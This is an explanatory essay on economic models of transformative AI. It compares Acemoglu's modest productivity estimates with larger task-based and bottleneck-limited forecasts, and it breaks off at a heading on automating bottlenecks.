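# How economists model transformative AI, and whether AI risk gets attention in proportion to its expected impact

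## The question and the economics it needs

The economics of transformative AI studies what happens to production, wages and growth if machines do most or all of the work that people now do. Economists who study this disagree by more than a factor of ten about the effect on growth. Some expect AI to add one percentage point or much less to annual growth. Others, including Moll and Imas, expect gains that are large but limited, because machines cannot speed up every task. A third group takes seriously the possibility that the world economy could grow by 20 or 30 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now.

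A second dispute, over whether AI risk gets attention in proportion to its expected impact, depends on the first. AI risk is the chance that advanced AI does severe harm, up to and including human extinction. Growth forecasts are one of the few ways to put numbers on its impact, which is why Davidson (2021) took up the growth question in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* He wrote for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to weigh AI risk against its other causes. Strong economic reasons to expect 3 percent growth until 2100 would have ruled out the kind of AI it had in mind arriving this century, but he found none. Growth and danger are only loosely related, though. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may bring its harms sooner,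 because damage to one link can be enough to break a chain.

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, discusses both that forecast, which failed, and Simon's economic argument that if computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though the machine is better at both jobs. Mainstream economists came late to the question of what happens when machines can do all human work. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of academic economists in the United States, held its first conference on AI in 2017, and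 the 2019 book from it dealt mainly with narrow systems that do one task well. For an NBER conference on transformative AI, at Stanford in September 2025, the organisers told authors to assume machines equal to the brightest human minds and to work out what follows. Sixteen of the resulting studies make up Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), which the NBER dates to 4 September 2026.

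Two facts about computing make the assumption less fanciful than it was in 1960. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025), the main review of the field's models, reports both. The first is that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the world has human ones, and that capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. This figure depends heavily on that condition and on the estimate of how much computing a brain does. The second is that the computation many AI capabilities require has tended to halve each year.

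### Output, inputs and two steady facts

Output is the value of what an economy produces in a year. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures it for a country and gross world product for the planet. Labour is the work people do, and capital is the lasting equipment they do it with, from buildings to computers. Robots and AI chips count as capital too, which matters for everything that follows. A production function is an equation that turns amounts of these inputs into an amount of output:

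Y = A · F(K, L)

Here Y is output, K capital and L labour. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined capital and labour. If the same workers with the same equipment produce 1 percent more than last year, TFP has risen by 1 percent. Economists calculate TFP growth by subtracting the growth explained by capital and labour from total output growth, so it includes the effects of better technology and management as well as measurement error.

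In the United States, GDP per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. For the period since the 1950s, Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, attributes 1.3 points of that 2 percent to total factor productivity (TFP), 0.5 points to a better-educated workforce and 0.2 points to a larger share of the population in work. TFP growth in private business slowed from 1.1 percent a year between 1990 and 2003 to 0.6 percent between 2003 and 2022, so a technology that added half a point a year would only restore the pace of the 1990s.

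The most important fact on the sceptical side is the steadiness of the 2 percent growth rate. *The Facts of Economic Growth* shows income per person rising from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. A straight line drawn in 1929 through the logarithm of income since 1880, and extended to 1987, would have missed by only about 5 percent. Electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived during those 150 years. Jones observes, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), that none of them seems to have changed the long-run rate. Perhaps 2 percent growth requires a run of such inventions, in which case AI may be the next one.

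Growth has not been steady over a longer span. In the data Davidson uses, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The ancient figures are much less certain than the modern ones, and Davidson relies on the modern trend to forecast the near future. But anyone who thinks 2 percent growth is permanent has to explain why it began so recently.

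The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, has also held roughly constant across industrial countries. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, capital starts with 33 percent of income and land with 5 percent, which leaves about 62 percent for labour. Nicholas Kaldor identified steady growth and a steady labour share in 1957, and economists have built much of modern growth theory around these two "Kaldor facts".

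Whether AI could break them depends above all on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Suppose wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by raising the ratio of machines to workers by half a percent, the elasticity is 0.5; if they raise it by 2 percent, it is 2. A standard production function with a constant elasticity ε makes the consequences visible:

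Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/ε

At ε = 1, the formula becomes √(KL). Suppose an economy starts with one unit of labour and one of machines, each earning half of all income, and the quantity of machines then grows 100-fold while the workforce stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output, as a multiple of the start | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 99% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% |
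| 2 | 30 | 9% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | 1% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, adding machines can at most double output, because people become the scarce input and limit production. Above 1, machines alone can sustain growth, and labour's share shrinks towards zero. Wages can still rise as that share shrinks. In the third row, workers receive 9 percent of a much larger total, and their wages rise more than fivefold. In the last row, wages stay the same. Other assumptions, such as scarce land, can lower wages, and Trammell and Korinek regard the effect on wages as an open question.

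The cited evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at or below 1 for today's economy as a whole. Growth has therefore had to come from technology that makes each worker more productive, while capital grows in step with output. The same reasoning applies to tasks. If one task stays slow or still needs people while machines speed up the others, and the others cannot substitute for it, that task limits total output. Economists call such a task a bottleneck or weak link.

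### What counts as transformative, and what as explosive

Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI by the elasticity of substitution, as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. Under almost any standard assumptions, growth then speeds up sharply and the labour share falls, so neither Kaldor fact holds. The exception is an economy in which machines build machines unaided while consumer goods still need people, with an elasticity of exactly 1. Consumption could then grow fast while labour's share of it stayed constant. Trammell and Korinek consider this an edge case and set it aside.

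Open Philanthropy's older definition goes by historical size. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as transformative if it brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He knew this left much to judgement and added a more detailed version, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

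- It does everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It does, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of total wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

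The last route could transform the world without adding anything to GDP, which no definition built on growth would register.

Readers have often taken "transformative AI" to mean something smaller. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complains that people take it to mean the "4th industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. On the six measures of human well-being and power that he charted, the change after the original Industrial Revolution was far larger than the changes after the world wars, the Black Death, and the second and third industrial revolutions. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* shows that policy writers also use the phrase loosely, some of them to mean an effect the size of electricity's. By that standard, a technology could be transformative and still leave growth at 2 percent, as electricity apparently did.

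Another usage defines transformative AI by what the machines can do, whatever effect they have. The NBER volume works from a phrase of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who described a "country of geniuses in a data center". *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, spells this out as millions of systems at or above the level of the best human minds in virtually all cognitive fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. The choice of definition matters because an economist who defines transformative AI by ability can say that it will arrive and raise growth only a little, which would be a contradiction if the term were defined by effect. From here on, the term is defined by effect and means AI that breaks the long-run pattern of growth, or of the labour share, on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

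Explosive growth is a narrower idea, defined by a growth rate. Davidson defines it as growth in gross world product of more than 30 percent a year. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used about 20 to 30 percent, roughly ten times the present rate, to define transformative AI itself. The discussion below uses the looser range, because the dispute doesn't depend on whether the figure is 20 or 30. The world economy has never grown at close to either rate. These rates are for total world output, whereas the familiar 2 percent is growth in output per person in the richest countries. Population growth and catching up by poorer countries account for most of the gap between that 2 percent and the world's 3 percent.

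### Levels and rates

Some forecasts of AI's effect give a level (how much richer people will be by a certain date), and others give a rate (how fast the economy will grow each year). A level can be converted to a rate, because an economy that becomes m times as rich in T years has grown at an average yearly rate of m^(1/T) − 1. For doublings, Jones uses a shortcut, which is to divide 70 by the number of years the doubling takes to get the yearly rate in percent. This works well for low rates and less well for high ones.

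| Growth per year | Years to double | Multiple after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.35 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 15 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

An economist can reject explosive growth and still expect an upheaval. Forecasting that everyone will be twice as rich in 15 years means predicting growth at more than double the American trend, but still far from explosive. Even a tenfold rise in 15 years, which would take a country from lower-middle income to the top of the world rankings, requires growth of less than 20 percent a year.

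Ten years of data might well make a one-off gain from AI look more important than a permanent rise in growth, even when it matters less. Suppose AI makes the economy 20 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, and the gain arrives over ten years. Growth runs about 1.8 points higher for that decade and then returns to its earlier rate. If AI instead raises growth from 2 to 3 percent permanently, it adds only 10 percent to output in the first ten years, but it overtakes the one-off gain in the nineteenth year and has added over 60 percent by the fiftieth. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) puts American GDP at about $32 trillion in 2026, so even the one-off gain would be worth more than $6 trillion a year.

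### Four kinds of attention

"Attention" needs the same care as "growth", because people who say that AI risk gets too much or too little of it often mean different things. They may mean money from foundations, governments or companies, researchers' working time, the thought of futurists (the fairly small set of people who write about the long-run future), or notice from the public and politicians. Each has its own total, so the same amount can be a large share of one and a tiny share of another. A foundation that spent half its budget on AI risk would be giving it very high priority, but the sum would be a tiny fraction of any large government's spending.

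Claims that sound opposed can therefore both be true. When Erik Brynjolfsson opened the 2025 conference by telling economists to "radically increase our attention to AI", he was talking about researchers' time, and about AI's whole effect on the economy more than its dangers. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists safety risks as one of nine challenges. The economist Robin Hanson's complaint that AI risk takes up too much attention is about futurists, and it can be true even if too few economists study the subject.

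Expected impact, the other half of the comparison, is the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. An unlikely outcome can therefore matter a great deal if it is large enough. In 2016 Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and thought that, given the stakes, this was enough to justify treating AI risk as a major priority.

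Even so, matching attention to expected impact is only a rough rule. How much good an extra dollar or researcher does depends on leverage, meaning how much one more unit of effort today would change the outcome. Leverage can be low for an enormous problem that nobody yet knows how to influence. It can also differ between the four kinds of attention, since a field may be short of able researchers while it has more money than it can usefully spend.

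## The case for modest effects: counting the tasks AI makes cheaper

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on growth comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize for work on institutions and prosperity. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates that AI will raise American total factor productivity (TFP) by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He counts the tasks that AI will make cheaper, estimates how much cheaper they will become, and multiplies. This method lets critics identify which number they think is wrong, as several economists have done.

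### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose legal services make up 2 percent of an economy's output and a new tool cuts the cost of producing them by 10 percent. According to Hulten's theorem, productivity in the whole economy rises by about 2 percent of 10 percent, which is 0.2 percent. Nobody has to work out how law firms reorganise or where the spare lawyers go. In a competitive economy, prices already reflect what workers and equipment would be worth elsewhere, so moving a few of them around adds almost nothing to the direct saving. Applied to tasks, the theorem gives:

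TFP gain ≈ share of output in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Counting tasks can also produce large estimates. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* uses much the same reasoning to play down AI, arguing that if it doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which together make up roughly 20 percent of the American economy, total output would rise by only 20 percent. But a gain of that size spread over ten years would nearly double American growth from its long-run rate for the decade.

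### Acemoglu's inputs

No official statistics record either the share of affected tasks or the saving in them, so Acemoglu builds each from two estimates. The MIT Stone Center, a research centre on work and inequality that he co-directs, sets out his values in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*:

- **Exposure, 20 percent.** This is the share of output in tasks that AI could affect. It comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who judged which tasks language models could make much quicker.
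- **Profitability, 23 percent.** This is the share of exposed tasks in which using AI would pay. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated it for computer vision, meaning software that interprets images.
- **Labour saving, 27 percent.** Noy and Zhang (2023) found a gain of 40 percent among professionals using ChatGPT, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) found 14 percent among customer-service staff. Acemoglu takes the average.
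- **Labour's share of cost, 53.5 percent.** AI saves on the worker's time but not on the office or the computer, so the saving applies only to this part of the cost.

Multiplying exposure by profitability gives 4.6 percent of output. Multiplying the labour saving by labour's share gives a 14.4 percent cost cut in those tasks. Multiplying the two results gives 0.66 percent.

GDP rises somewhat more than TFP, because higher productivity makes it worth investing in more equipment. Infobae's *Daron Acemoglu, economista turco y premio nobel, sobre la productividad* (2026) gives Acemoglu's range for the GDP gain as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade. At the current size of the American economy, this modest gain would still be an extra $350 billion to $510 billion a year by the end of the period.

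Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, mainly because the early studies measured tasks that are easy to learn. A customer's query is either resolved or not, and a model can learn from thousands of resolved ones. Many other tasks depend on context and have no agreed measure of success. Allowing for them lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain to roughly 0.55 percent, the figure Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. Checking the output also takes up part of the time that automation saves. Acemoglu has dictated his writing since 1997 because of trouble with his hands, and Inc. Russia relays his complaint that software advertised as 99 percent accurate still forces him to reread every letter, since the remaining 1 percent can change the meaning.

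Adjustment is also slow and costly. Firms have to reassign tasks between people and machines and retrain their staff, and Acemoglu points out that only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s, some forty years after the first central power stations. His critics Aghion and Bunel (2024) draw the opposite conclusion from the same history in *AI and Growth*. They count about thirty years from the invention of electricity to its productivity gains, date AI from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, and conclude that its gains are due in the next few years. The analogy can't settle the timing, because the answer depends on which year counts as the invention of AI.

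Acemoglu also warns that some of the new tasks AI creates will have negative social value, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. Since spending on manipulation counts towards GDP, this is a reason to value the rise in output less, not to expect a smaller one.

### The same formula with a tenfold larger result

Philippe Aghion, who won a Nobel prize in 2025 for work on innovation and growth, and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France put other numbers into Acemoglu's formula. They got 0.68 points of TFP growth a year. The MIT Stone Center compares the inputs:

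| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** |

Aghion and Bunel don't really disagree with Acemoglu about labour's share. They say they kept his value, and a share of about 57 percent reproduces the 0.71 percent figure in his April 2024 draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted. He seems to have lowered the share afterwards. Most of the gap between the estimates comes from exposure and profitability, which together make a difference of more than sixfold.

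Acemoglu has the better evidence on exposure. The 60 percent figure comes from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who looked at the abilities jobs require rather than at individual tasks. A job can require abilities that AI has and still contain many tasks AI cannot take over. Their study also doesn't measure shares of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel have to assume that the exposed share of GDP would be similar. The two task-by-task studies they cite put exposure at 18.5 and 19.9 percent.

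Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on profitability. The 23 percent figure is the share that was worth automating at the prices of the time, so applying it to a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also projected how the share would change as costs fall. If costs fall by about 22 percent a year, an estimate of the recent decline in the price of computing, the profitable share reaches about 50 percent within ten years. If they halve each year, it reaches about 80 percent. Trammell and Korinek find that the computation needed for many AI capabilities has tended to halve each year, which favours the higher end, although computing is only part of what a firm pays to deploy a system.

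Aghion and Bunel estimate larger labour savings than Acemoglu because they choose different studies. They include an experiment in which AI raised programmers' productivity by 55.8 percent, which Acemoglu left out because the task was too narrow. For customer-service staff, they use the gain of about 25 percent reached after a few months, while Acemoglu uses the initial 14 percent. Both sides also overstate the saving a little by treating a rise in productivity as an equal fall in cost, when a worker who handles 25 percent more calls costs only 20 percent less per call.

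Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that this estimate is very uncertain. Using the lowest and highest values they consider reasonable for each input gives a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points of extra growth a year. As a cross-check, they suppose that AI matches earlier technologies, which gives 1.3 points a year based on electricity in Europe in the 1920s and 0.8 points based on the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. This is weak support, because the dispute is about whether AI is comparable to those technologies. In both methods, the extra growth ends once the whole economy has adopted AI.

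Later applications of the framework have mostly produced estimates closer to Aghion and Bunel's. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project gains separately for 65 American industries and arrive at up to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* gives 0.4 to 1.3 points for countries such as the United States and Britain, depending on how fast firms adopt AI, and 0.2 to 0.8 for countries such as Italy and Japan. Those figures are for labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment, so they are not directly comparable with TFP. According to *AI Economics* (2026), the AI company Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points from records of how people use its model Claude. This range needs more caution than the others because people presumably bring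 Claude the tasks it is good at, and because Anthropic sells the product.

### Old inputs and newer evidence

Both sides' figures for exposure and labour savings come from studies published in 2023, when chatbots did little besides answer questions. The profitability figure comes from a 2024 study of a different kind of AI. Even the optimistic estimate is therefore a forecast about the models of three years ago, used as people used them then.

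Evidence since then is mixed. Acemoglu acknowledges that models have improved faster than he expected, which is a reason to raise the estimate of exposure. But in his recent essay, as Inc. Russia summarises it, he says that engineers lose much of their time to debugging AI-written code, and that doctors often do worse when they try to combine AI tools with their own judgement. Several studies have found no noticeable productivity gain at most firms that adopt AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, likewise judge the effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Weak early results are consistent with both Acemoglu's prediction and Aghion and Bunel's electricity analogy.

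*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from The Anthropic Institute, models three possible paths to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI affects 20 percent of tasks and does 20 percent of the work in them, close to Acemoglu's values, and TFP rises by 0.7 percent in six years. In its extreme scenario, those shares rise to 50 and 60 percent, the assumed savings are much larger, and TFP rises by 13.4 percent. GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030. The scenarios show how widely reasonable guesses about the inputs now range, and how much the results depend on these inputs, which nobody can yet measure. They don't show that Acemoglu is wrong, because the paper doesn't assign them probabilities.

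In October 2026 Acemoglu repeated his forecast that AI would take over about 5 percent of what people do and add about 1.5 percent to GDP over ten years. He now explains the 5 percent more simply. He reckons that by the end of the 2020s AI will be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20 percent of American work, and that if it spreads as electricity and computers did, firms will automate a quarter of that work within ten years. The quarter is close to the 23 percent in his paper, but he now bases it on the speed of adoption rather than the cost of computer vision. This answers Aghion and Bunel's complaint about falling prices, since cheap technology can still spread slowly, but a central number now depends on a historical analogy. He calls the 5 percent "no more than a guesstimate", as Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon* reports.

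In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), Acemoglu concedes that there is "no doubt" current models have impressive capabilities. He still expects AI agents, which pursue goals on their own, to help with particular tasks rather than replace whole jobs. He told Digital Today that an X-ray technician's job, for example, consists of 30 different tasks.

### Where the formula stops working

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. It holds each task's share of output fixed, but when a task becomes much cheaper, its share of spending changes. Whether that share rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table compares Acemoglu's case with one in which AI cuts costs by 90 percent in tasks that make up half of output.

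| Elasticity between tasks | Gain with Acemoglu's inputs | Gain in the drastic case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69% | 130% |
| 1 | 0.72% | 220% |
| 2 | 0.77% | 450% |
| Simple multiplication | 0.66% | 45% |

Acemoglu's answer is small because his inputs are small, and replacing the shortcut with a more elaborate model would barely change it. In the drastic case, the shortcut is badly wrong because the true gain depends mostly on substitution, which the formula leaves out. Fixed shares also look tolerable for changes of the size that most economists expect this decade. Filippucci and colleagues let the shares move and looked for a Baumol effect, in which slow-improving industries take up a growing part of the economy and slow overall growth. They conclude that it could limit growth, but only slightly.

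The formula also has a ceiling. If AI could profitably do every task in the economy and cut labour costs to zero, the multiplication would give a gain of 57 percent over ten years, or less than 5 percent a year. Converting the cost cut properly into output raises that to about 9 percent a year. No choice of inputs can produce growth of 20 or 30 percent a year, so a low result from this formula is not evidence against explosive growth.

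Two omissions, research and new kinds of work, matter more over longer periods. Aghion and Bunel leave out AI's effect on the discovery of new ideas, which they think could raise growth permanently, so they say their estimate may be a lower bound. (They also leave out the dominance of a few large firms over data and computing power, which could make the estimate too high.) *Contra Acemoglu on AI* notes that Acemoglu's headline figure counts only two of the four ways he lists that AI could raise productivity, automating existing tasks and helping people do them. Yet he told Lichtenberg that the real promise lies in letting workers do things they could not do before. He leaves this out of the total because he thinks the industry is building tools to replace people instead. He may be right, but this is a prediction about what companies will build, and better data on today's tasks would not test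 it.

Acemoglu accepts that more capable machines would change the result. He told Lichtenberg that really large gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning machines that can do nearly all the mental work people do. He doubts that they are near, because current models still handle context and judgement badly. His forecast for the decade depends on that doubt at least as much as on Hulten's theorem.

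## The case for large but limited effects: tasks that machines cannot speed up

Other economists set aside Acemoglu's doubt that machines will soon do most mental work, but still expect growth to stay well below 20 or 30 percent a year, probably for decades. They argue that even when an economy becomes extremely good at some tasks, the tasks it can't speed up still limit its growth.

### Baumol's cost disease

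The idea goes back to the economists William Baumol and William Bowen, who studied the finances of the performing arts in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and minutes as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces many times more than before. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in step with factory pay, or too few people would become musicians, so concerts get more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It slows growth across the whole economy only if buyers keep spending on products with slow productivity growth as their prices rise.

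Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, describes a simplified economy with two products, information and handicrafts. Suppose each starts with half of all spending, productivity in information grows by 10 percent a year, and productivity in handicrafts never grows. Total output grows by 5 percent a year at first. If the elasticity of substitution between the two products is 0.5, the share of spending that goes to information shrinks as information gets cheaper. After 50 years that share is about 8 percent, and growth has fallen below 1 percent. If the elasticity is 2, spending shifts towards information and growth approaches 10 percent.

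Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, examined 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 and found that spending tended to rise most where prices rose most, a pattern that slows growth. He also points out that elastic demand could speed up growth but could never make it unbounded, because that would require information to replace labour, energy and materials in production. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, but overall economic growth did not accelerate.

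### Output made from many tasks

The formula that economists use for this is a version of the constant-elasticity (CES) function given earlier for capital and labour, with tasks in place of the two inputs:

Y = (Σ wᵢ xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here xᵢ is the amount of task i done relative to its starting amount, wᵢ is the task's weight (its initial share of output), and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose half of all tasks, by weight, become ten times as productive and nothing else changes.

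| Elasticity between tasks | Output if half the tasks become 10 times as productive | Output if they become infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the tenfold improvement already delivers most of the possible gain. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that if tasks accounting for a share s of output become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent.

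They then suppose that AI becomes infinitely good at half of what people are paid for, roughly the work a person could do remotely on a computer, which accounts for about a third of GDP. Output rises by less than 20 percent if the elasticity is 0.3, by 50 percent if it is 0.5, and more than threefold if it is 0.75. According to Thinking Aides' blog post *The Compounding Fail*, Jones treats the 50 percent figure as a decade of growth and converts it to 5 percent a year. Thinking Aides objects to this conversion. With compounding, the rate is about 4.1 percent a year, which would still be a very large addition to American growth.

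These ceilings assume that every worker stays in the same task, but people whose work machines take over can move into the slow tasks and ease the bottleneck. If the half of the workforce that AI displaced did the remaining human tasks as well as the people already doing them, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be close to 50 percent. In the simpler example in the table, the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4. The drastic case in the previous section gave larger gains because it allowed for this movement. Displaced lawyers will not all make good electricians or nurses, so the actual limit presumably lies between the ceilings with no movement and those with fully successful movement.

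### What the evidence on elasticities supports

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Nobody has measured it directly for the whole economy, so they rely on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Gechert and colleagues' review of many studies finds a mean of 0.3, Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates should be upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, because they also reflect firms switching tasks from people to machines, which makes capital look like a better substitute for labour.

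A computer chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, the owners of computers should be earning a growing share of national income. Their share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but had fallen to 3.0 percent by the 2020s. This is better evidence than the wage and price studies of what happens when one input improves enormously, but these computers could do only a narrow range of work.

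The evidence makes an elasticity below 1 a sensible starting assumption, but it doesn't establish how tightly output is limited. If half of all tasks became infinitely productive and workers stayed in their current tasks, output would rise by 35 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and to five times its original level at 0.7. Both values are within the range of published estimates. The studies also measure responses to ordinary changes in wages and prices. An elasticity that holds when machines get 5 percent cheaper may not hold when they get a thousand times cheaper, because firms would then have a strong reason to redesign their work around the slow steps.

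### Automation since 1950

"Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth", a chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in the NBER's 2019 book on AI, presents a well-known model of these limits. In their model, machines take over more tasks, but growth remains limited by whatever is essential and hard to improve. Growth can still explode if AI fully automates both the production of goods and the discovery of ideas. Benjamin Jones and Liu later used a similar model to explain how a century of automation could leave growth and the labour share steady. Automating another task raises capital's share of income, while making machines better at the tasks they already do lowers it, and the two effects can cancel out.

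Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much automation has contributed. In their account, a firm hands a task to a machine at the moment when the machine becomes as cheap as a person. The switch itself therefore saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the pace of machines. Growth in TFP has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

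TFP in American private business grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti put the baseline at about −0.1 percent, capital's share at 35 percent and the gap between machines and people at 3.6 points a year, so nearly all the growth came from machines improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at those they already did, because the unautomated tasks would have held back output.

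This result is fragile. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each decade, a measurement they call "heroic". It suggests that the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation actually went half as fast, the estimated gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and most of the result disappears. The estimates have also changed between drafts. The February abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) put the gap at 5 points or more, while the March draft put it at 3 or more. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) summarises a February seminar at which the share of past growth attributed to automation was "around half".

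If the historical account is roughly right, it supports both sides. Bottlenecks have held growth to about 2 percent, but growth happened at all because firms kept automating them.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti use these historical estimates to simulate the future. In the simulation, new ideas make machines better, so firms automate more tasks, output rises, and the economy can pay for more research. They run the simulation at two speeds.

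In the slow version, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises slowly to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. In the fast version, the whole economy follows the pattern of the computer industry, with machines improving 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. At that point the equations no longer describe a possible economy, but growth would be explosive well before then.

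The fast and slow versions differ in how strongly the loop from ideas to output reinforces itself. Jones and Tonetti summarise this strength in one number, and growth explodes if it is above 1. It is 2.06 in the fast version and 0.95 in the slow one. Even 0.95 implies that growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year if the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero, but getting there takes an extremely long time. Because 0.95 is so close to 1, a small error in the inputs would completely change the long-run result, although the next 75 years would look much the same.

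Neither version is a forecast. The slow one assumes that AI will be no more disruptive than earlier automation, which is much of what people disagree about. The fast one starts with growth at twice the rate the United States has had, so its delay of about 40 years before the explosion is more useful than its calendar dates. Jones and Tonetti describe the two as extremes, but the fast version may not be one. The computation that many AI capabilities need halves every year, which is a much faster improvement than 9.5 percent, though this applies to software and not to nursing or construction.

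Charles Jones's 2026 essay for general readers describes the same two futures in words. AI may be another general-purpose technology, like electricity and semiconductors, that continues the transformation of the past century. Or this time may be different, because machines could eventually do every task a person can do, more cheaply. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but he expects weak links to slow the acceleration. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Kling (2026), in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, considers this a fairly standard economist's view. However, Jones doesn't treat slow growth as certain, and he co-wrote the Anthropic Institute scenarios, including the extreme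 one.

### Automating the bottlenecks

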